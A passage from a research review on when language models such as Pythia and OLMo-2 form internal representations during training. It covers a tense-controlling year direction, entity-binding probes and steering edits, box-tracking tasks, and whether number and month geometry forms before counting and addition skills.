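Another way to study the effect of the data's date is to train on text in chronological order. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes models with one checkpoint for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained further on newer text. If the associative year comes from the data, it should advance steadily across these 26 checkpoints. A probe for dates would be harder to interpret on them, because the newest text is also what the model trained on last. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), models fine-tuned on six datasets in sequence linearly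 encoded how recently they had trained on each. OLMo-2's data is shuffled within each stage, so this problem arises mainly at the boundary between stages.

### A year direction in OLMo-2 7B

The associative year describes a model's output. To find the internal activity behind it, van Adrichem and colleagues searched OLMo-2 7B for a single direction in the residual stream that controls the choice of tense.

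Take a base prompt, "In 1960, there", and a source prompt, "In 2050, there". Let $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ be their vectors at the same layer and token, and let $u$ be a direction of length 1. The intervention replaces the part of the base vector that lies along $u$ with the corresponding part of the source vector:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (u \cdot h_{\text{source}} - u \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,u .$$

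Everything orthogonal to $u$ stays the same. The model then continues from $h'$. If it predicts "will" instead of "was", the swap worked. The researchers trained $u$ on 20,480 pairs of prompts with years from 1000 to 4000 and tested it on 1,024 other pairs. They repeated the search for each token and layer.

A trained direction worked at the last token of the year from layer 4 to layer 22. (OLMo-2 splits a year such as 2002 into "200" and "2".) A random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of pairs, the same share in which both years already take the same tense. In a network with random weights, a trained direction never worked.

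In the early layers the direction isn't specific to dates. When the source vectors came from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is", where 1945 is only a number, the swap still controlled the tense in at least 91% of cases from layer 1 to layer 8. By layer 22 this had fallen to 35%. The early layers may therefore encode something like the size of a four-digit number, which later layers treat as a date when the context calls for it.

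The direction carries information about the year in the prompt, not about the current year. The model's "now" is implicit in the point along the direction where its prediction switches from past to future tense. The test uses only these two tenses, so it can't show whether the direction holds the exact year or only whether that year is past or future.

The search used a trained model, so it doesn't show when the direction formed. Researchers could repeat it at successive checkpoints on both sides of the stage boundary. If a direction found before the boundary still worked afterwards, but the switch came at a later year, the second stage would have changed which year the model treats as current without rebuilding its representation of years.

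### An internal present or a learned association

These results could mean that OLMo-2 uses a single internal representation of the present to choose a tense, or that it has learned which tense usually goes with each year, and an apparent present emerges from these separate associations. If the model has a single representation, giving it a new date should change both the year it states and the tenses it uses.

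A model's associative year mostly doesn't follow the year given in its instructions. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model with the current year in its instructions, then gave it 351 different years. The declarative year matched the instructions in 94.6% of cases and the associative year in 1.7%. Editing the weights could change either one, but the other hardly moved. Some larger models adjusted their tenses more often, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B matched 53% of the years.

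The eight models fine-tuned on shifted years give more specific evidence.

| Year the shift aimed for | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

The associative year moved well into the future but never below 2020, and it didn't follow the largest shift at all. Separate associations would explain this pattern. Pretraining text has many past-tense sentences about 2005 and few about 2035, so a small amount of new data can change the tense for 2035 much more easily than for 2005. A shift of 18 years turns sentences about the 2010s into past-tense sentences about 2028 to 2037, which are just after 2023. A shift of 200 years moves them to the 2210s, and the years just after 2023 get only the rarer sentences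 about the 1820s and 1830s.

OLMo-2's choice of tense also doesn't match the dates of named events. Given "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to the 2028 Games, it favored the past tense. This is weaker evidence, since sentences that open this way usually describe past events and the model may not have learned the date of those Games. Its factual answers don't consistently reflect one current year either. When completing statements about the most recent World Cup host, Nobel laureate and similar facts, the two pretrained models gave the answer that was current in 2023 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time.

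*The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for an internal present. It asked 12 finished models, none of them from Pythia or OLMo, to rate how similar pairs of years are. Larger models tended to treat years as more alike the further they were from a point near the present, much as people do with distant dates. But where that point could be estimated, it ranged from 2010 to 2024, and most of the analysis fixed it at 2025. Embedding models showed a similar uneven spacing of years, which suggests that much of it comes from the training text.

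The effect of a year in the prompt on a model's factual recall also varies between people and organisations. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020, so a model needs the year to choose the team. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied four finished models from other families. They estimated the average change that a year makes to the vectors of other people and organisations, and applied it to the vector of the person or organisation in the prompt. This reproduced at most about a quarter of the year's real effect.

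The evidence therefore favours learned associations as the explanation for the tenses OLMo-2 uses. These associations are more general than memorised phrases, since they work in many sentences and a single direction can control them. They may be hard to change because so much text supports them. Karkada and colleagues prove for word embeddings that when a shared hidden variable, such as time, affects many words, the resulting pattern is robust to changes in the counts of individual word pairs.

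### Other checkpoint studies of dates

The earlier paper *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined when Pythia models learn a simpler ability, knowing that a later year has a larger number. It gave the models sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The score for this example is the total probability of valid endings (33 to 99) minus the total for invalid ones (00 to 32).

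This ability appeared just after 2 billion training tokens, and models with more than 160 million parameters learned it at about the same rate. It appeared immediately after induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, appeared at around the same time. Both kinds of head contribute to the task. By the end of training, Pythia 1B and the first OLMo 1B each gave a valid year 99.6% of the time, according to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026).

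A model can succeed at this by comparing two-digit numbers, without any information about when 1732 was. Hong, Ma and Zhao report in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) that the geometry of months and hours also forms early, reaching half its final strength in OLMo-2 7B by 21 billion tokens. Neither result shows when a model forms a historical timeline. To find that out, researchers would have to repeat Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for years of death and release dates at successive checkpoints, and nobody appears to have published such a study for Pythia or OLMo.

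## Tracking entities described in the prompt

When a prompt describes which objects are in which boxes, a model has to link each object to its box, keep these links separate, and find the right one when asked where an object is. Researchers use the term "binding" for the link between an entity and a property assigned to it in the prompt.

### Declared, updated and computed state

In "The key is in the red box", the key's location is a declared state because it appears in the prompt. If the prompt continues "Anna moves the key to the blue box", the location becomes an updated state, and the first sentence is no longer true. A computed state may not appear in the text at all. For example, after the program lines "x = 4" and "y = 3 * x - 5", y is 7, but there is no 7 in the prompt to copy.

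A probe can fail differently on each kind of state. With a declared state, it might detect that the prompt mentions a red box without detecting what is in the box. With an updated state, it might detect the old location, which is still in the prompt. With a computed state, it might detect a number in the program that happens to equal the result.

### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found vectors that do this linking. One of their prompts places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair a shared tag, which it adds to the residual-stream vectors of both members. For the countries,

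$$z_{\text{France}} = f(\text{France}) + b_1, \qquad z_{\text{Thailand}} = f(\text{Thailand}) + b_2 .$$

Here $f$ is the part that encodes the country. The binding vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ depend only on whether the pair comes first or second in the prompt. The vectors for Alice and Bob each contain a tag that matches the tag of that person's country. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag matches his.

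To test this, they estimated $b_2 - b_1$ by averaging over 500 prompts. They added the difference to France's vector and subtracted it from Thailand's. This should give France Bob's tag and Thailand Alice's tag, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. In LLaMA-30B, a Meta model, accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags of the names as well as the countries restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

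Feng and Steinhardt found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the effect grew stronger with model size. Binding vectors also transfer between tasks. In prompts with three people, vectors estimated from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own vectors and 31% for random ones. However, they also found a question-answering task that the model solves with a different mechanism.

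Later work refined this account. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a direction that encodes the order in which pairs appear, and changing a model's activations along it made the model swap the bindings. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that models combine such positional tags with a lexical mechanism, which finds a property by its partner's name, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the property. All these experiments used fully trained models, so they can't show when in training a model starts to bind.

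### Binding at Pythia and OLMo-2 checkpoints

Only Ravulapalli and Chadha appear to have probed bindings across these suites' checkpoints. They used the test described earlier, in which each prompt assigns one task to each of six entities, and guessing among those six tasks scores 0.167. They draw new pairs for every prompt and put a block of distractor tokens between the list and the question. The model is right if it scores the correct task highest among all 25 candidates.

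The probe is a linear classifier fitted to the vector at the last token, in a fixed middle layer.

| Pythia size | Checkpoints | Rank correlation of probe accuracy with training step | Final probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 9 | −0.24 | Near baseline |
| 410M | 10 | 0.47 (not significant) | Near baseline |
| 1B | 14 | 0.89 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| 1.4B | 7 | 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| 6.9B | 7 | 0.96 | 0.65 to 0.71 |

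The rank correlation is 1 if each checkpoint scores higher than the one before. Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven checkpoints, only one rises throughout and one falls throughout, so the p-value for the 1.4-billion-parameter model is 2 in 5,040, or 0.0004. These figures show that accuracy rose but not when, because the correlation would be 1 whether accuracy rose steadily or mostly in one jump between two checkpoints.

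*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), an earlier study of fully trained models, supports the view that such probes recover the binding itself. The study kept a list of eight entity-task pairs fixed and asked about each entity in turn. A probe that detected only which tasks were in the list, or which came last, would be right one time in eight. Probes did better than that in 15 of 16 models, all except Pythia-410M.

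The OLMo-2 results look similar but are harder to check. Probe accuracy rose over 14 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model (rank correlation 0.85) and ended at 2.33 times the baseline. Over 17 checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.68 and accuracy ended at 1.58 times the baseline. Ravulapalli and Chadha released these scores without the program that produced them, so nobody can check how it chose the layer. Choosing the layer with the best test score would inflate accuracy, which is why they excluded one of their Pythia analyses.

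The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed no trend over six checkpoints, but the last was at 34 billion tokens, less than 1% of its main training stage. Probe accuracy was 0.787 in a separate test of the finished base model, so the binding probably becomes decodable later in training. Supervised fine-tuning then raised probe accuracy to 0.953 and cut errors from 194 to 58 in 400 prompts.

Researchers who compare checkpoints also have to decide whether to fit a new probe at each one. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. The score of a probe fitted before this training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the first probe's drop therefore came from the old probe no longer fitting the changed model.

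### Small models and the number of bindings

The flat curves at 160 and 410 million parameters don't rule out entity tracking in small models. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested fully trained Pythia and OLMo-2 models on short stories in which someone moves objects between places such as a box and a drawer. A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to a continuation that takes the object from the right place than to one that takes it from a wrong place, so guessing gives 50%. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. At 410 million, it already matched human accuracy of about 79%.

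These stories are easier than the lists of pairs because they contain only one to four objects, use ordinary sentences and offer only two answers. In the published examples from the two simplest levels, the correct continuation also repeats more places from the story than the incorrect one does, and a model could prefer it for that reason alone. But the models don't seem to rely on where objects usually go, since replacing the objects with made-up words changed accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points.

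The number of bindings probably matters too. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave finished models increasingly long lists and recorded the length at which recall fell below the midpoint between chance and its level for a single pair. This length was three pairs for Pythia-410M, four to six for the larger Pythia models they tested, up to 12 billion parameters, and 16 for OLMo-2 7B. A list of six is therefore at or beyond this point for every Pythia size from 410 million up, and Pythia-410M might show a decodable binding with only two pairs.

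In the same work, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained small transformers on the task from scratch. Among the runs that learned it, doubling the number of pairs multiplied the typical training time by about four to six. If ordinary pretraining is at all similar, when binding forms depends on how many pairs the test contains, so a study should report results for several numbers of pairs.

### A second measurement at 1.4 billion parameters

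To check their main result, Ravulapalli and Chadha wrote a second implementation that shares no analysis code with the first and ran it on every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. Probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, while the model's accuracy reached 0.610. At the last checkpoint, the probe recovered the right task on 95.3% of the prompts the model got wrong.

In the first implementation, probes on the same finished model reached an accuracy of about 0.70 in the best layer and 0.38 in the last. The gap between what a probe recovers and what the model answers therefore depends heavily on the layer and the details of the test.

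The gap between probe and model grew by 0.18 for every tenfold increase in training, but Ravulapalli and Chadha detected no difference in when the two curves began to rise. The estimated lag was about 15% in training steps, with an interval from a 21% lag in the opposite direction to a 63% lag. The probe's accuracy was already above 0.167 at the first checkpoint, so the start of its rise is left-censored. If that checkpoint is step 0, 0.261 would be a fairer baseline.

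So the probe's accuracy rose further than the model's, but this experiment doesn't show that it rose first.

### Steering the model towards the probe's answer

To find out whether later layers respond to the decoded binding, Ravulapalli and Chadha edited the model's activity. Suppose the correct task is "paint", but the model answers "sweep" while the probe's answer is "paint". They change the vector $h$ at the last token to

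$$h' = h + 0.5\,\lVert h \rVert\, u ,$$

where $u$ has length 1 and points from the model's answer towards the probe's. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the model and the probe agree, the vector stays as it is.

This edit was compared with two controls of the same strength. The oracle edit always steers the model toward the correct task, even when the probe is wrong, and the random edit steers it in an arbitrary direction. The table gives the share of the model's errors that each edit corrected.

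| Model | Step | Errors | Oracle edit | Probe edit | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

Correcting errors is useful only if the edit doesn't spoil too many right answers. Over all prompts, the probe edit slightly lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at step 8,000, from 0.255 to 0.238, but raised it from 0.323 to 0.753 at the end of training. The edit also slightly lowered the 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy at step 8,000 and raised it from 0.321 to 0.597 at the end of training.

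The probe edit may have improved because the probe's targets got better or because later layers became more responsive to edits. The oracle control helps separate these explanations. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the oracle edit already corrected 80% of errors at step 8,000, so the later layers could respond to edits by then.

The counts also limit how often the probe could have been wrong. At step 8,000, the oracle edit corrected 80% of errors and the probe edit corrected 19%. The two edits are identical when the probe is right, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 61% of errors. At the end of training, the probe edit corrected 64%. If edits towards a wrong task work no better than random ones, which corrected 8%, the probe was then wrong on at most 39%. Under that assumption, better targets explain much of the improvement at this size. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't draw this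 conclusion because they didn't save the per-trial records needed to measure directly how often the probe was wrong.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the oracle edit itself improved from 46% to 87% between these checkpoints, so better targets can't fully explain the change. Part of it could come from the layer, which was chosen separately at each checkpoint.

Steering shows that changing the activations along this direction can change the answer the later layers produce. Without steering, the model might still retrieve bindings through a different mechanism.

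### Whether the output loses the binding

When a probe finds the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, it does not follow that the information was inside the model and got lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small counterexample with two classes, here two boxes.

Suppose a key is equally likely to be in the red box or the blue box, and the model's final internal state perfectly records which box holds it. The model uses this state to compute a score for each box and answers with the higher-scoring one.

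| True location | Internal state | Score for red | Score for blue | Model's answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red box | 0 | 0 | −2 | Red | Red |
| Blue box | 1 | 0 | −1 | Red | Blue |

The model always answers "red", so it is wrong whenever the key is in the blue box, and the probe is right in all of those cases. The model makes these errors only because its score for "blue" is always lower than its score for "red". The scores still contain the key's location, since a rule that answers "blue" when the blue score is above −1.5 and "red" otherwise is always right.

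The same point can be put in terms of entropy, $H$, which measures remaining uncertainty. Let $Z$ be the true location, $R$ the internal state, $S$ the scores and $\hat{Z}$ the model's answer. In the example,

$$H(Z \mid R) = 0, \qquad H(Z \mid S) = 0, \qquad H(Z \mid \hat{Z}) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Information about $Z$ is lost between the state $R$ and the scores $S$ only if $H(Z \mid S)$ is larger than $H(Z \mid R)$. Comparing a probe's output with the model's answer can't establish whether this happens, because that comparison leaves out the scores.

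A proper test compares a decoder of the internal state with a decoder of the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted both at two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, using differently worded prompts for fitting and testing. On errors at the last checkpoint, the two decoders had almost the same prediction loss. The score decoder's loss was 0.007 lower, with an interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher. At step 1,000, the score decoder did clearly better.

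The test found no sign that the output discards the binding, but it was a weak test. On late errors, the state decoder was right 14% of the time and the score decoder 18%, about the same as guessing among the six listed tasks. With only 20 training examples per task and new wording at test time, neither decoder learned to recover the binding well, so their similar losses are weak evidence about how much information each source contains.

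When the model made errors in this test, the correct task came closer to ranking first by the end of training. It ranked second in 5% of these errors at step 1,000 and in 22% at the end. In the median case, the top-ranked task was about 19 times as probable as the correct one at step 1,000 and about five times as probable at the end.

### Moved objects and program variables

The results so far concern declared states. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested updated states with the Boxes task, in which a prompt lists the contents of several boxes and then describes objects being moved, added or removed. Their probes recovered an object's initially declared state with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but its updated state with only 0.00 to 0.29. A checkpoint study that used only unmoved objects would therefore provide little evidence about whether the model can follow a move.

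Probes for computed states gave mixed results. In six models that tracked a variable through Python programs, a probe often recovered the value when the model got it wrong, but it never did better than the model's own scores. In four code models tested on real programs, probes did about as well as guessing among the values visible in the prompt. In a third test, on predicting a program's output, probes recovered the input far more easily. Each model made only 7 to 12 errors in that test, too few to rule out that it encoded the correct answer even when it gave a wrong one. None of these tests followed computed states through pretraining.

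### Whether models keep a running state

A person reading about boxes being moved might update a mental picture after every sentence. A language model could similarly update an internal representation after each sentence, or it could work out the answer only when it is asked a question.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities on the Boxes task in finished models, mainly CodeLlama-13B. They trained two sets of probes on the last token of prompts such as "Box 1 contains the". The first set predicted where every object is, and the second predicted whether each object is in the box in question. For objects mentioned in the prompt, the first set stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the second reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The model therefore represented the contents of the requested box at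 that token, but had no readable record of what the other boxes contained.

Tang and colleagues also couldn't decode the updated contents of a box from the model's activations at the words that describe each move. The model seemed to gather the relevant objects from the whole prompt at once, and it did not work through the moves one by one in successive layers.

They also found that the model uses a shortcut for removals, attaching a "removed" tag to the object regardless of which box the prompt names. This shortcut should cause a mistake that a model with an accurate running state would not make. Suppose a prompt puts a hat in Box 3, says to remove the hat from Box 0, and asks what Box 3 contains. The hat should still be there, but CodeLlama-13B left it out in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the tag brought the hat back in 66% of CodeLlama-13B's failures and 59% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

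In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) reached a similar conclusion for swaps in Gemma and Llama models. Suppose Box R holds a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the prompt swaps their contents. When asked about Box R, the model follows the swap to Box S's original tag and retrieves the sock from where the prompt first mentioned it, rather than rewriting both bindings.

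A good decoder can make a model appear to keep a running state. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) recorded the activity of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each sentence in stories where people carry objects between rooms. A linear probe for the objects' locations was right 42.0% of the time, and a more elaborate decoder working from the same activity was right 98.1% of the time. This decoder first predicted where each person was and who held each object, carried these predictions from sentence to sentence, and applied the rule that a held object goes where its holder goes.

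But in that case the decoder does much of the tracking. When Liu kept the rule but had the decoder treat each sentence separately, accuracy fell to 46.2%. The model's activity evidently records what happened in the current sentence, which is enough for a decoder with a memory to reconstruct the rest.

These studies used finished models from outside Pythia and OLMo, so they don't show how an early checkpoint would behave, but they do affect how to interpret the Pythia curves. Ravulapalli and Chadha placed their probe at the end of the question, where the model may already have looked up the requested entity. The rise they found is best understood as the growth of this lookup, and a probe placed before the question might give a different curve.

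### The order in which retrieval develops in OLMo-2

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied a related kind of lookup. Its prompts label example sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" after sentences about food and "bar" after film reviews, and then give the model a new sentence to label. Because that sentence hasn't appeared before, the model has to find examples of the same class instead of an exact match.

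In three finished models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, attention heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the vector at its label. Heads in later layers compare the new sentence's class with these stored classes and copy the matching label. A separate signal indicates whether any label has occurred more than once. If none has, the later heads mostly attend to the start of the prompt, and the model tends not to give a label.

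Gao and Gao then looked for three of these behaviours in six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and five of OLMo-2 7B, using 30 prompts for each measurement.

| Behaviour | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a repeated label | By 21B tokens, the first checkpoint tested | By 42B tokens, the first checkpoint tested |
| Withholds a label when none repeats | Between 315B and 839B tokens | By 42B tokens |
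| Finds the label by class | Never | By 630B tokens |

They conclude that the parts develop in this order, which also makes sense because each depends on the ones before it. But neither model shows the whole sequence. The smaller model shows copying before withholding and never reaches the last step. The larger model already shows the first two behaviours at the first checkpoint, so only the last can be seen to emerge later.

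The evidence for the last step is also weak. At 630 billion tokens, OLMo-2 7B preferred the right label in 67% of cases, or about 20 prompts out of 30. Guessing between two labels would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The circuit itself also seems to change during training. Switching off the heads that detect repeated labels had opposite effects in the early and finished versions of the 7-billion-parameter model.

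Pythia-1.4B performed at chance on this task at all six checkpoints that Gao and Gao tested, although probes can recover name-to-task bindings from the same model. Looking up an entity by its exact name is therefore a different ability from looking up an example by its class, and their formation times should be measured separately.

The variety of the training data may affect when such mechanisms form. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to continue patterns such as "dog cup dog" with new words. To test whether a network represented the pattern separately from the words, they swapped its internal markers for the two patterns and checked whether its answer changed to match. When every training word could play either role in a pattern, the answer changed to match 98% of the time. When each word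 always played the same role, it almost never did, even though the network answered ordinary test prompts almost perfectly.

With small vocabularies, the networks first solved the task without the general mechanism and developed it only after much more training. Li and Webb also found that some of the same kinds of variety determine whether binding vectors form in a task that links entities to attributes. A checkpoint study that tracks only accuracy could therefore miss when a model starts to use binding vectors.

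## Whether representations form before the abilities that use them

Several studies of Pythia and OLMo-2 report that a probe can recover something from a model's activity well before the model can do anything with it. Such results can support three different claims:

- A fact is decodable before the model expresses it. A probe recovers the answer to a question at a checkpoint where the model's own output is still no better than guessing.
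- A geometry forms before the skill that needs it. The model arranges the months in calendar order before it can count forward through them. The probe and the test concern different things here, since the probe recovers the position of March and the test asks which month comes three months later.
- The geometry helps cause the skill. Without the calendar arrangement, the model would learn to count through the months later or not at all.

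The fact that a representation forms before an ability isn't enough to show that it helped produce the ability. For example, a model has almost certainly learned the capital of France by the time it can count through the months, but that knowledge isn't what enables it to count.

### Positions and steps in OLMo-2 7B

Hong and colleagues studied 36 sets of items, including months, colours, planets and countries. They chose coordinates for each set by hand, such as a circle for months, a helix for numbers and a sphere for places. They ran short prompts such as "The month of March" and measured how well they could linearly decode the coordinates from the vector at the last token. They did this at 11 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, nine of OLMo-2 1B and five of Pythia-6.9B.

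To measure the skill, they showed the model three solved examples and asked for the item a given number of steps after another item. They dated the geometry and the skill separately, each to the point in training where its score reached half its final level. The table gives their results for OLMo-2 7B.

| Items | Coordinates | Stepping through the items |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, number words | 4B to 21B tokens | 84B to 210B tokens |
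| Ordinals, months, hours | 4B to 21B tokens | 630B to 3.9T tokens |

The model therefore needed at least 30 times as many training tokens to step through the months as it needed before their positions could be decoded, and at least four times as many for numbers. This order is fairly secure, with a probability of at least 95% when Hong and colleagues resampled their data. The timing is much less precise, since the range from 630 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens covers more than four fifths of the model's main training stage.

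"Geometry" may also be too strong a word for what forms early. In finished models, Hong and colleagues could often decode the coordinates of a wrong shape almost as well as those of the right one. The early date therefore marks when the months' positions become recoverable, but the months may not lie on a circle by then.

The 36 sets include countries, world cities, US cities and landmarks. Hong and colleagues could decode the coordinates of these places from all eight finished models they tested, including Pythia-6.9B and three OLMo models, but they do not report when the representations formed. They also fine-tuned the 42-billion-token checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B on questions about which of two places is closer to a third. For countries and US cities, its accuracy on held-out questions was already near the maximum. So about 1% of the way through its main training stage, the model probably had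 enough rough geographic knowledge for a little fine-tuning to bring out. Some of this accuracy could come from shortcuts, since they found in a related experiment that some questions can be answered by choosing the shorter name or the name that is more often correct.

### Comparing an R-squared with an accuracy

Half of the final R-squared and half of the final accuracy are points on different scales. Suppose a model places each month on a line from 1 to 12 with a random error, then answers by rounding to the nearest month. Ignoring the wrap from December to January, and assuming the errors follow a bell curve, we get:

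| Typical error (months) | R-squared | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 0.74 | 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 90% |

In this example, only the precision of the positions improves. R-squared reaches 0.5 when the typical error is 2.4 months, but accuracy reaches 50% only when the error falls to 0.74 months. If precision improves slowly, the model can reach these two thresholds far apart in training, even though it has no separate skill left to learn.

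Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, compared log-probability with accuracy as measures of ability in small transformers trained on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. The log-probability of the right answer passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. At that earlier point, the models usually got 0 to 15% of answers right.

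A factor of this size could explain much of OLMo-2's delay for numbers. The factor of at least 30 for months is harder to explain this way, although small models on artificial tasks are only a rough guide to a 7-billion-parameter language model. A fairer comparison would score the probe by how often it picks exactly the right month.

### Harder skills come later anyway

To answer "three months after March", a model has to interpret the request, use the solved examples, count forward and produce the right word. Because the task has this many parts, the ability to do it will probably appear later in training than a decodable position, whether or not it depends on that position.

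Billa's results show how easily such an order can arise. The study tracked the effective number of dimensions that a model's final-layer activity occupies on each task,

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the $i$-th singular value, a measure of how strongly the activity varies along one direction. Four equally strong directions give 4, and a single dominant direction gives a value close to 1. In the small transformers, this number dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps on every task and then recovered.

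At medium difficulty, the smallest model learned to copy by step 700 and to multiply by step 6,900. The drop happened at about the same time for both tasks, so it clearly came before multiplication but not before copying. Any task learned late enough will follow a change that always happens early.

In Pythia-2.8B, Billa found that the geometry of the representations changed about 49,000 steps (103 billion tokens) before skill at logical deduction appeared, but found no such lead on easier benchmarks. The deduction test had only 26 questions, and the finished model got about half of them right. Billa concludes that geometry predicts a skill in advance only when the task is hard for the model. But the same pattern would appear if the timing of the geometric change were unrelated to the skill and hard tasks took longer to learn.

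In OLMo-2, the positions of numbers and months both became decodable between 4 and 21 billion tokens, but the model could step through numbers long before it could step through months. The timing of a geometry therefore seems to be a poor predictor of when the skill will follow. A better test would add a control task that is about as hard as counting through the months but doesn't require their calendar order, such as sorting them alphabetically. If the model learned both tasks at the same time, the early geometry would not explain the delay.

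### Pulling numbers towards a helix

To test whether geometry can help cause a skill, Hong and colleagues changed the geometry during training and measured how fast the model learned to add. Their target gives each number $x$ a position on four circles and a line:

$$F(x) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100;\ \frac{x}{100}\right).$$

On the circle with $T = 10$, numbers with the same last digit share a position. This suits addition, because adding numbers means adding their angles. For $47 + 38$, the two positions are 0.7 and 0.8 of a turn. Together they make 1.5 turns, which ends at the halfway point, the position of numbers ending in 5. The sum is 85. A network can compute the new position from the old ones, since

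$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

To pull the model towards this shape, they added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{CKA}), \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_H, K_F \rangle}{\lVert K_H \rVert\,\lVert K_F \rVert}.$$

The matrix $K_H$ holds the dot products between the model's vectors for every pair of numbers, after subtracting the average vector, and $K_F$ holds the same for the target points. CKA is 1 when the two arrangements match apart from rotation and overall size. Each number's vector is matched to that number's target point, so a helix with the numbers in the wrong order scores poorly.

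They fine-tuned the 9-billion-token checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B on 7,000 two-digit additions and tested it on others. With the pull toward the helix, the model reached 50% accuracy after 900 steps, compared with 4,150 without it. After ten passes through the data, accuracy was 99.9% with the pull and 61.9% without. A shuffled helix, which assigns the same points to the wrong numbers, didn't reach 50% within those ten passes. So the gain depends on giving each number the right position, and adding a loss term of equal weight isn't enough. A code that records the tens and units digits also led to 99.9% accuracy, though the model learned about 1.5 times more slowly with it.

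This is good evidence that a suitable arrangement of numbers can make a model learn addition faster, but weaker evidence about how OLMo-2 learned addition in its original training. In a separate comparison with less fine-tuning data, Hong and colleagues shifted the number geometry of early checkpoints towards that of the finished OLMo-2 7B.

| Checkpoint | No pull | Finished model's own geometry | Helix |
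|---|---|---|---|
| 9B tokens | 5.3% | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| 42B tokens | 18.0% | 17.6% | 28.3% |
| 84B tokens | 56.6% | 59.4% | 66.4% |

Supplying the early checkpoints with the finished model's geometry, a rough helix with a CKA of about 0.76 to the ideal one, gave almost no benefit. If they had struggled with addition because they lacked this geometry, it should have helped.

The pretrained models may already have had most of what the clean helix provides. That would fit how early the geometry formed. It would also fit a result from Hong and colleagues, who trained small models from scratch and found that they gained 75% to 85% as much from OLMo-2's number geometry as from the clean helix. A geometry may speed up learning in a model that lacks it, but once the geometry has formed, something else limits the skill.

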